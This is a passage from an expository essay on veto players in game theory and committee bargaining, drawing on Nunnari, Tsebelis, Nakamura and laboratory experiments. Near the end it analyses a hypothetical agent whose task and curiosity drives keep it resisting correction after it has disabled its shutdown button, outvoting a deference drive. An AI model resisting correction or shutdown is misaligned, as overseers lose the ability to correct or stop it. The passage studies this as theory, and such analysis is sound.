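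*Coalitional games with veto players* (Arin, Feltkamp and Montero, 2012) includes a short proof that the serial rule's division is always in the core. Take any coalition that lacks at least one player, and let k be the missing player with the lowest d. The coalition is worth at most d_k, because it doesn't include k. All the players with a lower d are in the coalition, and together they receive all of the first d_k of the total. The coalition therefore gets at least its worth.

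### Bargaining towards the serial rule

The serial rule can also result from bargaining. *Implementing with veto players* (Arin and Feltkamp, 2005) describes a one-round procedure in which a veto player proposes a division, which may leave part of the total unused. The other players then accept or reject it in turn. A player who accepts gets the amount proposed. If a player rejects, a fixed formula settles the dispute between that player and the proposer, leaving everyone else's amount unchanged.

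The formula starts with the combined amount proposed for the two players. It subtracts the most that the proposer could keep by forming a coalition without the responder and paying its other members their proposed amounts. The responder gets half of what remains, or zero if nothing remains, and the proposer gets the rest of the combined amount. The responder has no outside option because a coalition without the veto player is worth nothing.

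Suppose Ann proposes 80 for herself and 5 each for Bob and Carol. If Bob rejects, he and Ann have 85 to divide. Ann could keep 55 by working with Carol and giving her 5, so Bob gets half of the remaining 30, which is 15. The proposal is now 70 for Ann, 15 for Bob and 5 for Carol. If Carol also rejects, she and Ann have 75 to divide. Ann could keep 55 by working with Bob, so Carol gets half of the remaining 20, which is 10. The final division is 65, 15 and 10, which is the nucleolus. No other proposal would get Ann more than 65 if Bob and Carol respond in their own interest.

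In other games, the proposer may prefer to waste part of the total. Arin and Feltkamp describe a five-player game in which the veto player and any three others can secure 8, and all five can secure 12. The nucleolus gives the veto player 4 and the others 2 each. As proposer, the veto player can get more by proposing 8 for himself and nothing for the others, which leaves 4 unused. A responder who rejects this still gets nothing, because the proposer can secure the same 8 with the other three.

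This happens because a larger total can reduce the veto player's nucleolus share. If all five players together could secure only 8, the nucleolus would give the veto player all 8. Under the serial rule, nobody's share falls when only the whole group's worth rises, and the veto player in this example gets 8.8 of the 12.

Arin and colleagues add further rounds so that players can bargain over the unused part. The amounts agreed in each round are final, and a coalition's worth in the next round is reduced by what its members have already received. If there are at least as many rounds as players and responders consider only the current round, the serial rule gives the only equilibrium outcome, regardless of the order in which they respond.

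In the bakery, Ann can start by proposing 60 for herself and nothing for the others. Neither worker gains by rejecting this, because Ann could make at least 60 with the other one. Of the remaining 30, Ann and Bob can secure 10 without Carol, but Ann and Carol can secure nothing without Bob, so Bob now has a veto over it too. Ann proposes 5 each for herself and Bob, and then an equal three-way split of the last 20, which all three are needed to earn. She gets 71.7 instead of 65 because she first settles the part of the profit she could make with either worker.

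Responders who look ahead may behave differently. Arin and colleagues give an example with five players and a total of 51, in which the proposer and one responder have vetoes. The serial rule would give each veto player about 20.2. Instead, the proposer waits until the second-to-last round, then proposes 10 for himself, 10 for the other veto player and 5 for a weaker third player. The other veto player responds first and can't gain by rejecting. The third player then rejects, even though this transfers his 5 to the proposer, because rejecting makes him harder to replace in the last round, where all five players get 5.2.

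The proposer finishes with 20.2, slightly more than under the serial rule. The other veto player gets only 15.2, almost 5 less, despite having a veto. This result depends on the order in which players respond. If weaker players have to respond before stronger ones, a veto player can secure as much as the proposer, and the serial rule is again the only equilibrium outcome.

### Objections that nobody can answer

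The core rules out any division that some coalition could improve on by leaving, even if someone could respond with a different deal. The bargaining set takes such responses into account. A player objects to another's share by naming a coalition that excludes the other player and could pay all its members more. The other player can answer with a coalition that excludes the objector, gives its members at least their current shares, and matches the objection's offer to anyone in both coalitions. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has such an answer.

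In three-person majority rule, the equal split is in the bargaining set even though the core is empty. If Ann objects to Carol's share by offering Bob a better deal, Carol can match the offer and still keep at least a third.

*On the core and bargaining set of a veto game* (Bahel, 2016) studies a class of games with veto players that generalises big boss and clan games. According to Guardiola and Meca's summary, Bahel characterises the core of these games and shows that the core equals the bargaining set.

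We can see why when no coalition is worth more than the whole group. If a division is outside the core, some coalition that includes the veto player could do better by leaving. Someone outside that coalition must have a positive share, because its members together receive less than the coalition is worth, and therefore less than the total. The veto player can object to that person's share. Any answer would need a coalition that includes that person but not the veto player. Such a coalition is worth nothing, so it can't give the person their current share. The objection therefore stands, and the division is outside the bargaining set too.

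### Players who may fail to take part

So far, every player who joins a coalition has been certain to take part. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) starts with a simple game and gives each player an independent probability of being available. A coalition's worth is then the probability that its available members can win.

Suppose Ann is certain to be available to sell her painting, but Bob and Carol each have only a 50% chance of being available to buy it. Ann and either buyer are worth 0.5 together, and all three are worth 0.75, the chance that at least one buyer is available. Each buyer now has a marginal contribution of 0.25 because the other might be unavailable. The core allows each buyer anything from 0 to 0.25, so it guarantees Ann only 0.25, a third of the total, whereas she got everything when both buyers were certain to be available.

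Ann still has her veto, since no group can sell the painting without her. Bachrach and colleagues prove that a veto player in the original game remains one whatever the probabilities are. The core also remains non-empty, because giving the whole expected prize to a veto player is stable.

A game without a veto player can gain a non-empty core when participation is uncertain. Suppose each person in a three-person majority game is available with probability p, independently of the others. A pair wins only if both are available, so its worth is p². The worth of all three is the probability that at least two are available, or 3p² − 2p³. An equal split gives each pair two thirds of this amount, which is at least p² when p is 0.75 or less. If p is 0.5, each pair is worth 0.25 and all three are worth 0.5, so an equal split gives each pair about 0.33 and is in the core. If p is 0.9, a pair is worth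 0.81 but would get only about 0.65 from an equal split. The core is then empty, as it is when everyone is certain to take part.

Bachrach and colleagues show the same effect with a network of five links, a to e. Three routes connect its source to its destination, one using a and b, another using c and d, and the third using a, e and d. No link is on every route, so no link has a veto. Links a, d and e each work with probability 0.5, and b and c each work with probability 0.1, so the whole network connects the source to the destination with probability 0.19875. Their printed division of this value gives too little to the coalition of a, c, d and e, but their conclusion is correct. Giving 0.03 to each of a, b, c and d and 0.07875 to e gives every coalition at least its own probability of connecting the source to the destination.

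Uncertainty isn't always enough to make a game stable. If we remove link e and keep the other probabilities, two separate routes remain, each worth 0.05. Together they are worth only 0.0975, because the prize is no larger when both routes work. No division can give each pair of owners the 0.05 it could secure alone, so the core is empty again.

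## What veto players obtain in bargaining models and experiments

Unlike the core, the bargaining procedure behind the serial rule specifies who makes proposals and what happens after a refusal, but it lets only veto players propose. In most committees, other members can propose too, and after a refusal either time passes and the prize shrinks, or an earlier agreement stays in force. A veto player's share depends heavily on which of these happens.

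### Dividing a prize once

Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, models committees that bargain until they reach a decision. He concludes that players without a veto get zero in every equilibrium, which is also their payoff in the core. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, describes Winter's result as a limiting case. The veto player gets less when players lose more from delay, and the other players' share approaches zero only as that loss does.

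To see why delay matters, we can add a veto player to the standard model of legislative bargaining, which David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. Ann, Bob and Carol divide a prize of 1. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, proposes a division. If Ann and at least one of the others vote for it, it passes and the game ends. If it fails, the prize shrinks to a fraction δ of its previous size and a new round begins.

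Suppose each player follows the same strategy in every round. Let V be Ann's expected share at the start of a round, and W be Bob's or Carol's. After a refusal, Ann expects δV and each of the others expects δW, so these are the lowest offers they will accept. When Ann proposes, she needs only one partner. She offers δW to Bob or Carol and keeps 1 − δW. When Bob or Carol proposes, Ann is the partner, because nothing passes without her. She gets δV, the proposer keeps the rest, and the third player gets nothing. Averaging over the three possible proposers gives

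V = (1 − δW)/3 + 2δV/3.

The expected shares add up to 1, so W is (1 − V)/2, and V works out as (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ).

| Loss after a failed vote | Ann's expected share | If Ann proposes | If Bob or Carol proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 86% | 21% |
| 20% | 60% | 84% | 48% |
| 5% | 84% | 92% | 80% |
| 1% | 96% | 98% | 95% |

Without a veto, Ann would expect a third of the prize. When a failed vote destroys half the prize, the veto adds only about ten percentage points, so her expected share is far below the whole prize that the core predicts. The core's prediction becomes a good approximation when a failed vote destroys very little. Most of the increase in her share comes from rounds in which somebody else proposes. When Ann proposes, she does well even if a failed vote would destroy much of the prize, but so would a proposer without a veto.

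Ann does better when the players lose little by waiting, because the next proposer may leave out Bob or Carol if they refuse an offer. Ann doesn't face that risk, since no deal can pass without her. Bob and Carol therefore undercut each other, as the two buyers do in the market for Ann's painting, but they can do so for long only if waiting does them little harm.

Winter also studies setting a deadline and adding members without a veto, both of which limit a veto player's power in this model. Suppose delay doesn't reduce the value of the prize, but nobody gets anything if the committee hasn't agreed after T rounds. In the last round Ann gains nothing by blocking, so the proposer, who is equally likely to be any of the three players, takes the whole prize. Working backwards from there gives Ann an expected share of 1 − (2/3)(5/6)^(T−1), which is 33% with one round, 54% with three and 87% with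 ten.

Adding members has a weaker effect. If each round of delay reduces the prize's value by 5%, Ann expects 72% of the prize in a committee of five that needs three votes, including hers, compared with 84% in the committee of three. Her share is lower because she proposes less often and has to give part of the prize to two partners. But it still approaches the whole prize as the loss from delay goes to zero.

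The model also predicts how several veto players divide the prize, which the core leaves open. If Ann and Bob both have a veto and are equally patient, their combined share approaches 1 as the loss from delay approaches zero, and they split it in proportion to how often each proposes. If Ann proposes twice as often as Bob, she gets two thirds of it. The nucleolus would give them half each regardless of how often they propose.

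### When the last agreement stays in force

Many committees can revise their earlier decisions, which stay in force until then. Nunnari models this with three players who divide a dollar in each of infinitely many rounds. One of them, again called Ann, has a veto. In each round, a player chosen at random proposes a division, and it passes if Ann and at least one other player vote for it. If it fails, the default outcome is the previous round's division.

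Here δ measures patience. If δ is 0.75, a cent in the next round is worth three quarters of a cent now. Nunnari looks for equilibria in which players' strategies depend only on the division currently in force, not on how they reached it.

Suppose that Ann currently gets 40 cents, Bob 60 and Carol nothing. Ann needs one more vote to change the split, and Carol's is cheaper than Bob's because she has nothing to lose in the current round. If players cared only about the current round, Carol would let Ann take the whole dollar. A patient Carol wants to be paid for her vote, because she might be the next proposer. She could then take Bob's 60 cents, and Ann would agree because her own share would stay the same.

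To find Carol's price, let A be the value, now and in later rounds, of holding the 60 cents, and let P be the value of being in Carol's position at the start of a round. With probability one third, Carol proposes and gets A. If Bob proposes, he keeps his 60 cents and Carol waits for the next round, which is worth δP to her. If Ann proposes, she offers Carol just enough to match δP. So P = A/3 + 2δP/3, which gives P = A/(3 − 2δ).

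Refusing Ann's offer is worth δP to Carol, which is a fraction δ/(3 − 2δ) of A. The value of holding an amount is proportional to the amount, so Carol accepts that fraction of Bob's 60 cents. If δ is 0.75, the fraction is a half, so Carol accepts 30 cents, Ann gets 70 and Bob gets nothing.

Bob's vote is now cheaper than Carol's. The next time Ann proposes, she can buy it with half of Carol's 30 cents and raise her own share to 85. After that, she can buy Carol's vote again. Between Ann's proposals, Bob and Carol can take the remainder from each other, but they can't reduce Ann's share, because she vetoes any cut once one of them has nothing. Nunnari calls this a ratchet effect. The table gives Ann's share in cents after each of her proposals, if she starts with 40.

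| Patience (δ) | Partner's price, as a fraction of what the others hold | After one proposal | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 70 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 61.4 |

Ann never quite reaches the full dollar unless the players give the future no weight at all, in which case she needs at most two proposals from any starting point. Patience slows her down, whereas it brings her closer to taking everything in the committee that decides only once. This is because a larger share for Ann in the repeated game becomes the new default and permanently reduces what her partner can hope to take later, so a patient partner demands compensation for agreeing. A partner who accepts in the one-off game faces no such loss, because the bargaining ends there.

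Ann may also accept a smaller share than she already has. Suppose she has 40 cents, Bob 50 and Carol 10, and δ is 0.75. If Bob proposes 35 for Ann, 65 for himself and nothing for Carol, Ann votes for it, although she could keep her 40 by voting against. She gives up 5 cents now so that she can offer Carol less the next time she proposes. Under the old division, Carol would require 40 cents for her vote, leaving Ann with 60. Once Carol has nothing, she would require 32.5, leaving Ann with 67.5.

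This does not happen when the committee makes a single permanent decision. Nunnari (2018), in the working paper *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, solves that version for comparison. The veto player never supports a proposal that reduces his share, and his final share depends strongly on the initial division and the players' patience.

### Whether the veto player ends up with everything

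The published article proves that, for any starting division and any level of patience, there is an equilibrium in which the veto player's share gets arbitrarily close to the whole dollar. This is weaker than the working paper's claim that the share does get that close, because the repeated game has many equilibria, and in some of them the veto player's share stops well short of the whole dollar.

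When players are impatient enough, though, the only division that can last is the one that gives Ann everything. Nunnari's condition is δ < 3/5 when all three players are equally likely to propose. The result holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those in which strategies depend on the past.

For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each get a third of the dollar and expect this to continue for ever. Ann, who has the veto, offers to raise Bob's share at Carol's expense. At worst, Bob keeps the new amount in this round and for as long as he is the proposer in the rounds that follow, since a proposer can always choose to change nothing. The offer is then worth at least the new amount divided by 1 − δ/3, while keeping his third for ever is worth a third divided by 1 − δ. If δ is 0.5, Bob accepts anything above 55.6 cents. Ann can give him this out of the 66.7 cents that he and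 Carol hold between them, and raise her own share from 33.3 to 44.4 cents. Her veto protects that gain afterwards, so the equal division can't be stable.

In general, the partner with the smaller share holds at most half of what the two have together, so Ann can fund the offer from their combined shares if it is less than twice that partner's current share, as it is when δ is below 3/5. If δ is 0.75, Bob might need three times his current share to be sure the deal won't leave him worse off, and Ann can't always offer that much.

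When players are more patient, all three can keep getting a share. For every δ above 0.68, Nunnari constructs equilibria in which either one such division stays in force or the committee alternates between two, with Bob's and Carol's shares swapped. As δ approaches 1, any division that gives everyone something can be sustained in one of these ways, provided that Bob and Carol together get more than a quarter of the dollar.

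Nunnari rules these equilibria out by adding two requirements. One is continuity, which means that a small change in the current division makes only a small difference to what players expect in future. The other is consistency, which means that if a player without a veto proposes one division when another would also have passed, he must not choose the other when both are available again. Under these requirements, the only stable outcome is that the veto player takes everything, however patient the players are, as long as he sometimes gets to propose.

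Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, select equilibria differently and reach a different conclusion. They require an equilibrium to be coalition-proof, which roughly means that no group of players could gain by jointly switching to strategies that its members would then stick to. They also require players in the same position to behave alike. Only one equilibrium of the type they study meets both requirements. In that equilibrium, players without a veto protect each other from expropriation if they are patient and start with high shares, so the veto player can't take everything, even in the very long run.

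Bob and Carol can protect each other without caring about each other. Suppose they have 40 cents each and Ann offers Bob 60 to leave Carol with nothing. If Bob accepts, Carol will then settle for little in exchange for her vote, and Ann can use that vote to take Bob's 60 cents away. If Bob is patient, he may prefer 40 cents that last. Sethi and Verriest call this kind of equality "selfish egalitarianism". Nunnari cites a similar result from a 2017 model by Daniel Diermeier and colleagues, in which players divide identical objects that can't be split. With one veto player and two others, if the players are patient enough, the stable divisions are those that give the two others the same amount.

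In the example of Ann's painting, Bob and Carol would together amount to a second veto player if they could commit to acting as a pair. Patience can partly replace that commitment, because a patient buyer loses by being bought off. Whether it does depends on what Bob and Carol expect of each other. Continuity excludes expectations that change abruptly when a division shifts slightly, and coalition-proofness excludes equilibria that a group can and wants to abandon. Neither requirement follows from rationality alone, so the theory gives no single value for a veto when players are patient.

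### The power to propose

In both models, the veto player can propose as well as veto. Nunnari separates the two powers by varying how often each player proposes. In the equilibrium with the ratchet, Ann moves faster towards the whole dollar if she proposes more often. She has more opportunities to raise her share, and her partners demand less for their support because they are less likely to propose themselves. If she is the only proposer, they demand nothing extra, and she needs at most two proposals to take everything.

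If Ann can never propose, Bob and Carol offer her exactly her current share and take the rest, so she gets her initial share in every round. Nunnari proves that this holds in every equilibrium that is continuous and consistent. If Ann starts with nothing, she never gets anything, even though no change can pass without her vote. Similarly, a deference drive that could veto the agent's actions but never suggest any would keep its initial share but have no way to increase it.

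Sethi and Verriest also find that proposing too often can harm a player who has a veto, because it gives the other players more reason to cooperate with each other. The veto player can sometimes gain by giving them more influence over proposals, since this can break up their cooperation.

One part of Nunnari's analysis suggests the same thing. The patience limit of 3/5, below which only full appropriation is stable, is a special case of 1/(2 − p), where p is the chance that a given player without a veto proposes. If Ann proposes half the time, p is 0.25 and the limit is about 0.57. If she proposes a fifth of the time, p is 0.4 and the limit rises to about 0.63. Bob's vote is easier to buy when he proposes more often, because he is more likely to keep what Ann pays him. So at some levels of patience, an equal division might survive if Ann proposes often but not if she proposes less. This comparison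 only covers which divisions can last, and Ann might still move towards the whole dollar more slowly when she proposes less.

### Experiments with a shrinking prize

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested Winter's theory in the laboratory. The experiment was originally part of Sung's doctoral research. According to the *Dissertation abstract* (2007), the money shrank by 50% after each failed proposal in urgent committees and by 5% in non-urgent ones. Control committees had no veto player.

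For a committee of three, the model above predicts the following shares for the partner whose vote the proposer buys.

| Partner | Money shrinks by 50% | Money shrinks by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player | 21% | 80% |
| Member of a committee without a veto player | 17% | 32% |
| Player without a veto, bought by the veto player | 14% | 8% |

The shares that people accepted followed the same order, highest for veto players, lower for members of the control committees, and lowest for players without a veto in the other committees. These differences held across the whole distribution, not just on average. Players without a veto were also much more willing to compromise than veto players, and members of the control committees fell in between.

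The amounts fit the model less well. Partners consistently demanded more than the equilibrium share, except for veto players in non-urgent committees, the only case in the table where the predicted share is very large. A veto player who can expect 80% has little room to ask for more, while players predicted to accept 8% apparently hold out for a larger share. For players without a veto, the experimental results are therefore further from the core than the bargaining model predicts, since the core gives these players nothing at either rate of shrinkage.

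Sung also found that players without a veto favoured each other when they voted and made proposals. They leaned towards an alliance that would weaken a veto player, but this did not increase their final shares.

Committees with a veto player took longer to agree than committees without one, and veto players' proposals attracted less agreement than other people's. The model doesn't explain this difference, because in it the first proposal passes whether or not anyone has a veto. Delay reduced the money to be divided, especially in the urgent committees, where each failed vote halved what remained. A veto player can therefore get a larger share and still end up with less money, if the total shrinks enough.

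Sung concludes that the veto was too powerful when its holder was also the proposer, and suggests limiting veto players' right to propose, for instance by not letting them chair committees. The bargaining model supports this for a committee that decides once, since Ann does better when she proposes than when she responds. But Sethi and Verriest's result suggests that in committees that keep revising the same division, this reform could help the veto player by turning the other members against each other.

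*Strategic Alliances in a Veto Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested whether weaker players gain by joining forces. In the experiment, the players without a veto could form a coalition before dealing with the veto player. In theory this should strengthen them, as it did for the two bakery workers. Yet participants formed such coalitions much less often than the theory predicted, whatever the relative negotiating power of the two sides. Having the option to form them did not change how the veto player and the others divided the gains.

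The divisions in that experiment were also outside the core. Players without a veto thus kept something they would lose in a core division, and the possibility of an alliance doesn't explain it. A dislike of very unequal divisions might explain it, because people would then turn down small offers even when they had no better alternative. In laboratory experiments on other games of this type, proposers also usually keep less than the models predict, though more than an equal share.

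### An experiment with a lasting agreement

Nunnari tested the repeated game with 96 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. Each of the eight sessions had 12 participants, in four committees of three. One member of each committee had a veto and kept that role for the whole session. In every round the committee divided 60 tokens, worth $2, starting from a division the computer had chosen at random. All three members entered a proposal, and the computer picked one for a vote against the division in force.

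After each round, the roll of a die decided whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was 0.75 in half of the sessions and 0.5 in the other half. A lower chance gives players less reason to care about later rounds, so the 0.75 sessions represent more patient committees and the 0.5 sessions less patient ones. There were 160 games in the 0.75 sessions and 320 in the 0.5 sessions.

Nunnari sorts the divisions into groups according to who gets a substantial share. Three of these groups are the most informative.

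| Division | Share of rounds, patient | Share of rounds, impatient | Chance of lasting another round, patient | Chance of lasting another round, impatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto player gets at least two thirds | 36% | 43% | 98% | 97% |
| Everyone gets at least a quarter | 23% | 15% | 80% | 55% |
| The two others share most of it, veto player gets little | 4% | 2% | 67% | 29% |

(A division counts as lasting if the next one belongs to the same group, so the exact amounts may have changed.)

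Once a veto player had two thirds of the tokens, their share almost never fell back below that level. The veto player's average share rose from round to round and was higher in the impatient committees, as the theory predicts. When the veto player and one other member held nearly everything, the veto player had a 24% chance of reaching two thirds in the next round in impatient committees and a 14% chance in patient ones.

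Veto players also bought votes roughly as the model describes. In their successful proposals, the member who had been better off lost an average of 17 tokens in patient committees and 21 in impatient ones. Veto players kept about 8 of these tokens in patient committees and 13 in impatient ones, while their partners gained 9 and 6. More patient partners received more for their votes, as the model predicts.

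In the core, the veto player gets all 60 tokens, which is a poor description of a typical round. But the games were short, averaging about 5.3 rounds in the patient sessions and 2.6 in the others, and the veto player's proposal came up for a vote in about a third of those rounds. The repeated model doesn't predict that the veto player will have everything by then, so the experiment is better evidence about the direction in which the division changes than about the final division.

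Refusals were common, although every proposal passes in the equilibrium with the ratchet. By our calculation from Nunnari's counts, veto players' proposals passed 64% of the time in patient committees and 81% in impatient ones, compared with 51% and 56% for other members' proposals. After a refusal, the members still divided all 60 tokens under the old agreement, so no money was lost. The model predicts that veto players will accept their current share, but they did not simply do so. On average, the proposals that other members entered would have given the veto player no gain, while those that passed gave the veto player 4 more tokens than before in patient committees and 7 more in impatient ones.

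In the ratchet equilibrium, the next proposal replaces any division in which everyone has a decent share, whoever makes the proposal. The experimental results conflict most clearly with the equilibrium on this point. In patient committees, such divisions lasted another round in 80% of cases, significantly more often than in impatient ones. This fits the idea that patient players protect each other, and Sethi and Verriest report that their results match the existing experimental data better than earlier models do.

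Protection can't be the whole explanation, because such divisions also lasted in 55% of cases when the chance of continuing was 0.5. That chance is below Nunnari's limit of 3/5, and below the limit no equilibrium keeps these divisions stable. They probably lasted partly because members were reluctant to change an arrangement that seemed acceptable. There is also little sign of deliberate protection in the votes. If Bob and Carol were looking after each other, each should have been more willing to support a proposal from the veto player that treated the other well. In the patient committees, the other member's gain or loss had no detectable effect on their votes. In the impatient ones, they were less likely to vote for a proposal the more it gave the other member.

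## Vetoes over choices that cannot be divided

In the games so far, the players had a total to divide, so they could compensate anyone who disliked a proposal. Other decisions leave nothing to divide, such as whether a state signs a treaty or whether an agent complies with a shutdown command or resists it. To study these decisions, we drop transferable utility and assume only that each player ranks the alternatives.

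One alternative beats another if every member of some winning coalition strictly prefers it. The core is now the set of unbeaten alternatives, so it consists of outcomes and doesn't assign anyone a share.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote where to hold a meeting. Ann ranks Paris first, then Rome, then Vienna. Bob's order is Rome, Vienna, Paris, and Carol's is Vienna, Paris, Rome. Paris beats Rome with the votes of Ann and Carol, Rome beats Vienna with those of Ann and Bob, and Vienna beats Paris with those of Bob and Carol. Each city loses to another, so the core is empty. If the rule changes so that Ann has a veto and needs one partner, Bob and Carol can no longer replace Paris with Vienna. The other two comparisons stay the same, so Paris, Ann's favourite, is the only alternative in the core.

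### Nakamura's theorem

*The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (Kumabe and Mihara, 2008) studies how many alternatives a voting rule can handle before such cycles become possible. This limit depends on the rule's Nakamura number, the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. In three-person majority voting, any two winning coalitions share a member, but nobody belongs to all three of the two-person coalitions, so the Nakamura number is 3.

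Kenjiro Nakamura's theorem covers any finite set of alternatives, provided that no individual player's preferences form a cycle. According to the theorem, as stated in Ishikawa and Nakamura's *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (1979), the core is non-empty for every possible combination of preferences exactly when the game has a veto player or the number of alternatives is smaller than the Nakamura number. In three-person majority voting, the core is never empty with two alternatives, but with three, the majority's preferences can form a cycle that leaves it empty.

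To see why, suppose the core is empty. Every alternative then loses to some other one, so we can keep moving to one that beats it. Because the set of alternatives is finite, we eventually return to one we have already visited. A winning coalition supports each step in this loop. These coalitions can have no common member, because that player's preferences would run in a circle. The loop has at most as many coalitions as there are alternatives, so an empty core requires at least as many alternatives as the Nakamura number.

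Conversely, with that many alternatives, we can choose preferences that produce a loop. In the three-city example, each pair of players supports one step, and each player disagrees only with the step the other two support. The same construction works for any collection of winning coalitions with no common member.

In a five-person committee that needs four votes, a winning coalition leaves out at most one person, so it takes five coalitions for every member to be left out of at least one. With four alternatives, the committee therefore always has one that no winning coalition would agree to replace. If the Security Council needed nine votes out of 15 and had no vetoes, a winning coalition could leave out six members, and three coalitions would be enough to leave out all 15. Its Nakamura number would be 3, the same as for three people voting by majority.

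Without a veto player, the Nakamura number can't exceed the number of players, because for each player we can pick a winning coalition that excludes him. Kumabe and Mihara also show that a finite game without a veto player can have a Nakamura number above 3 only if its players can be split into two losing groups. In the five-person committee, a group of two and a group of three can block each other. A rule that can always handle three alternatives therefore gives some player or group the power to block.

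A veto player belongs to every winning coalition, so all winning coalitions share a member. The Nakamura number is then infinite by convention, and the core is non-empty for any finite number of alternatives.

This last part follows because a veto player's favourite alternative is always in the core. Another alternative could beat it only if every member of some winning coalition preferred that alternative. Every winning coalition includes the veto player, who likes no other alternative better than his favourite. If several alternatives tie for first place, all of them are in the core for the same reason.

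The proof requires the veto player to have a favourite alternative, which he might not have if there are infinitely many. For example, someone who always wants a larger budget has no favourite if the budget has no upper limit. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, therefore assume directly that each player has at least one alternative to which he prefers no other. Nakamura's condition then applies to infinite sets of alternatives too, even if players' preferences among their less favoured alternatives form cycles.

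### Three drives and three alternatives

A veto player's favourite need not be the only alternative in the core. Suppose an agent has a drive T to finish its task, a drive C to satisfy its curiosity, and a deference drive D. The agent can work and resist correction, work and accept correction, or stay idle. T and C both rank these alternatives in that order, from best to worst. D ranks resisting last and is indifferent between the other two. D has a veto but needs at least one partner to win, so the winning coalitions are D and T, D and C, and all three drives together.

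No alternative beats accepting correction or staying idle, because these two are tied as D's favorites. No alternative beats resisting either, because D would need T or C to join it in switching to another alternative, and both rank resisting first. All three alternatives are therefore in the core. If the drives were sharing a divisible prize, the core would give all of it to D, the sole veto player, but here the core includes resisting, which D likes least.

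Stricter tests of stability don't rule out resisting either. Kumabe and Mihara (2011) propose removing an alternative from the core if each member of some winning coalition would prefer something else, even if they disagree about what. Resisting passes because it is the favourite of both T and C, and every winning coalition includes at least one of them. Another test uses stable sets. No alternative in a stable set beats another one in it, and every alternative outside the set loses to one inside. *Stable Sets for Simple Games with Ordinal Preferences* (Muto, 1984) shows that Nakamura's condition for a non-empty core also guarantees exactly one stable set. In our example, that set contains all three alternatives, because none beats another.

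Suppose D prefers accepting correction to idling. D and T can then agree to move from idling to accepting, so idling is no longer in the core. Resisting and accepting both remain. If the agent continues its current behaviour until a winning coalition prefers something else, which of the two it ends up with depends on where it starts.

| Starting point | Result if D is indifferent between accepting and idling | Result if D prefers accepting |
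|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Work and accept correction |
| Work and accept correction | Work and accept correction | Work and accept correction |
| Work and resist correction | Work and resist correction | Work and resist correction |

An agent that starts idle will begin to work and accept correction. T and C would then prefer that it resist correction, but D blocks that change. If the agent is already resisting, perhaps because it has disabled its shutdown button, T and C can block the repair. D has the same veto and preferences in both cases. Its preference for accepting over idling matters only if the agent starts idle. If D were indifferent between those two but consented to changes that left it no worse off, an idle agent would still move to accepting, and a resisting agent would still not stop resisting.

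Resistance would drop out of the core if C preferred accepting correction, because D and C could then make the change together. It would also drop out if D were a dictator, because D could then make the change alone. Since D is not a dictator and neither T nor C wants to stop resisting, D's veto can only keep the agent from starting to resist.

### Stopping a change and bringing one about

The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures for these two kinds of power. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, calls them the power to prevent action and the power to initiate action. The power to prevent action equals Felsenthal and Machover's measure of blocking power, which is 1 for a permanent member of the Security Council. The power to initiate action is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win if the player joined.

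A permanent member's power to initiate action is only about 0.027, because 848 of the 31,920 losing coalitions would win if it joined. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the Council's original structure nearly immobilised it and that enlargement made this worse. We can check this by counting coalitions. Before 1965, 57 of the 2,048 possible coalitions (2.8%) were winning, compared with 2.6% afterwards.

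In the example of the three drives, D also scores 1 for power to prevent action. It scores 0.6 for power to initiate action, because by joining it could turn three of the five losing coalitions into winning ones. The measure depends only on the voting rule, not on what the players want. While the agent is resisting, D can't make any of these coalitions win a vote to stop, because T and C would refuse to join.

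The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of political systems on the idea that vetoes preserve whatever is already in place. In *Veto Players* (2002), he defines a veto player as an individual or group whose agreement a country needs to change its current policy, or status quo. The set of policies that could replace the status quo is its "winset". If the winset is empty, the status quo is in the core.

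Suppose two parties must agree on any change to a budget, and each prefers amounts closer to its own ideal. One wants to spend 40 million and the other 60 million. If the current budget is 30 million, both would prefer any amount above 30 million and below 50 million. If the current budget is anywhere from 40 to 60 million, every change would make one of them worse off, so the winset is empty. If the second party wanted 80 million instead, the winset would be empty for any current budget from 40 to 80 million.

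If two veto players want 40 million and 60 million, adding a third who wants 50 million makes no difference, because any change that the first two both prefer also suits the third. Tsebelis calls this absorption. We therefore can't judge how firmly vetoes protect a policy just by counting veto players, since two that want very different things can block more changes than ten that nearly agree.

Tsebelis applies the theory to budget deficits. Many economists had argued that governments with several veto players run higher deficits, because each player demands money for its own purposes. He argues that veto players instead preserve whatever a country is used to, such as high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. His study of laws on working time and working conditions supports the more general claim that vetoes slow change. Parliamentary democracies with few veto players passed significant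 laws of this kind more often than those with many, especially when those many players disagreed strongly. This evidence doesn't show that the policies in force were good. Tsebelis (2000) points out in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that whether someone should welcome policy stability depends on whether they like the status quo.

A veto also gives little control over which change takes place. In the budget example with a status quo of 30 million, the party that wants 60 can get almost 50 if it makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the other party proposes, the result is 40. Tsebelis traces the point to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes, the representatives of the common people, could only protest by veto while others held executive power. In Livy's account, the people would not have an equal share in government until they could hold executive office too.

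### When doing nothing changes something

So far, blocking has meant that the current state of affairs continues. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, notes that "default solution" would be more accurate than "status quo", because failing to agree sometimes produces something else. The vetoes of September 2026 could end the Iran sanctions panel's mandate only because the mandate needed a new vote to continue. If it had had no end date, Russia and China would have needed a resolution to end it, and any other permanent member could have vetoed that resolution.

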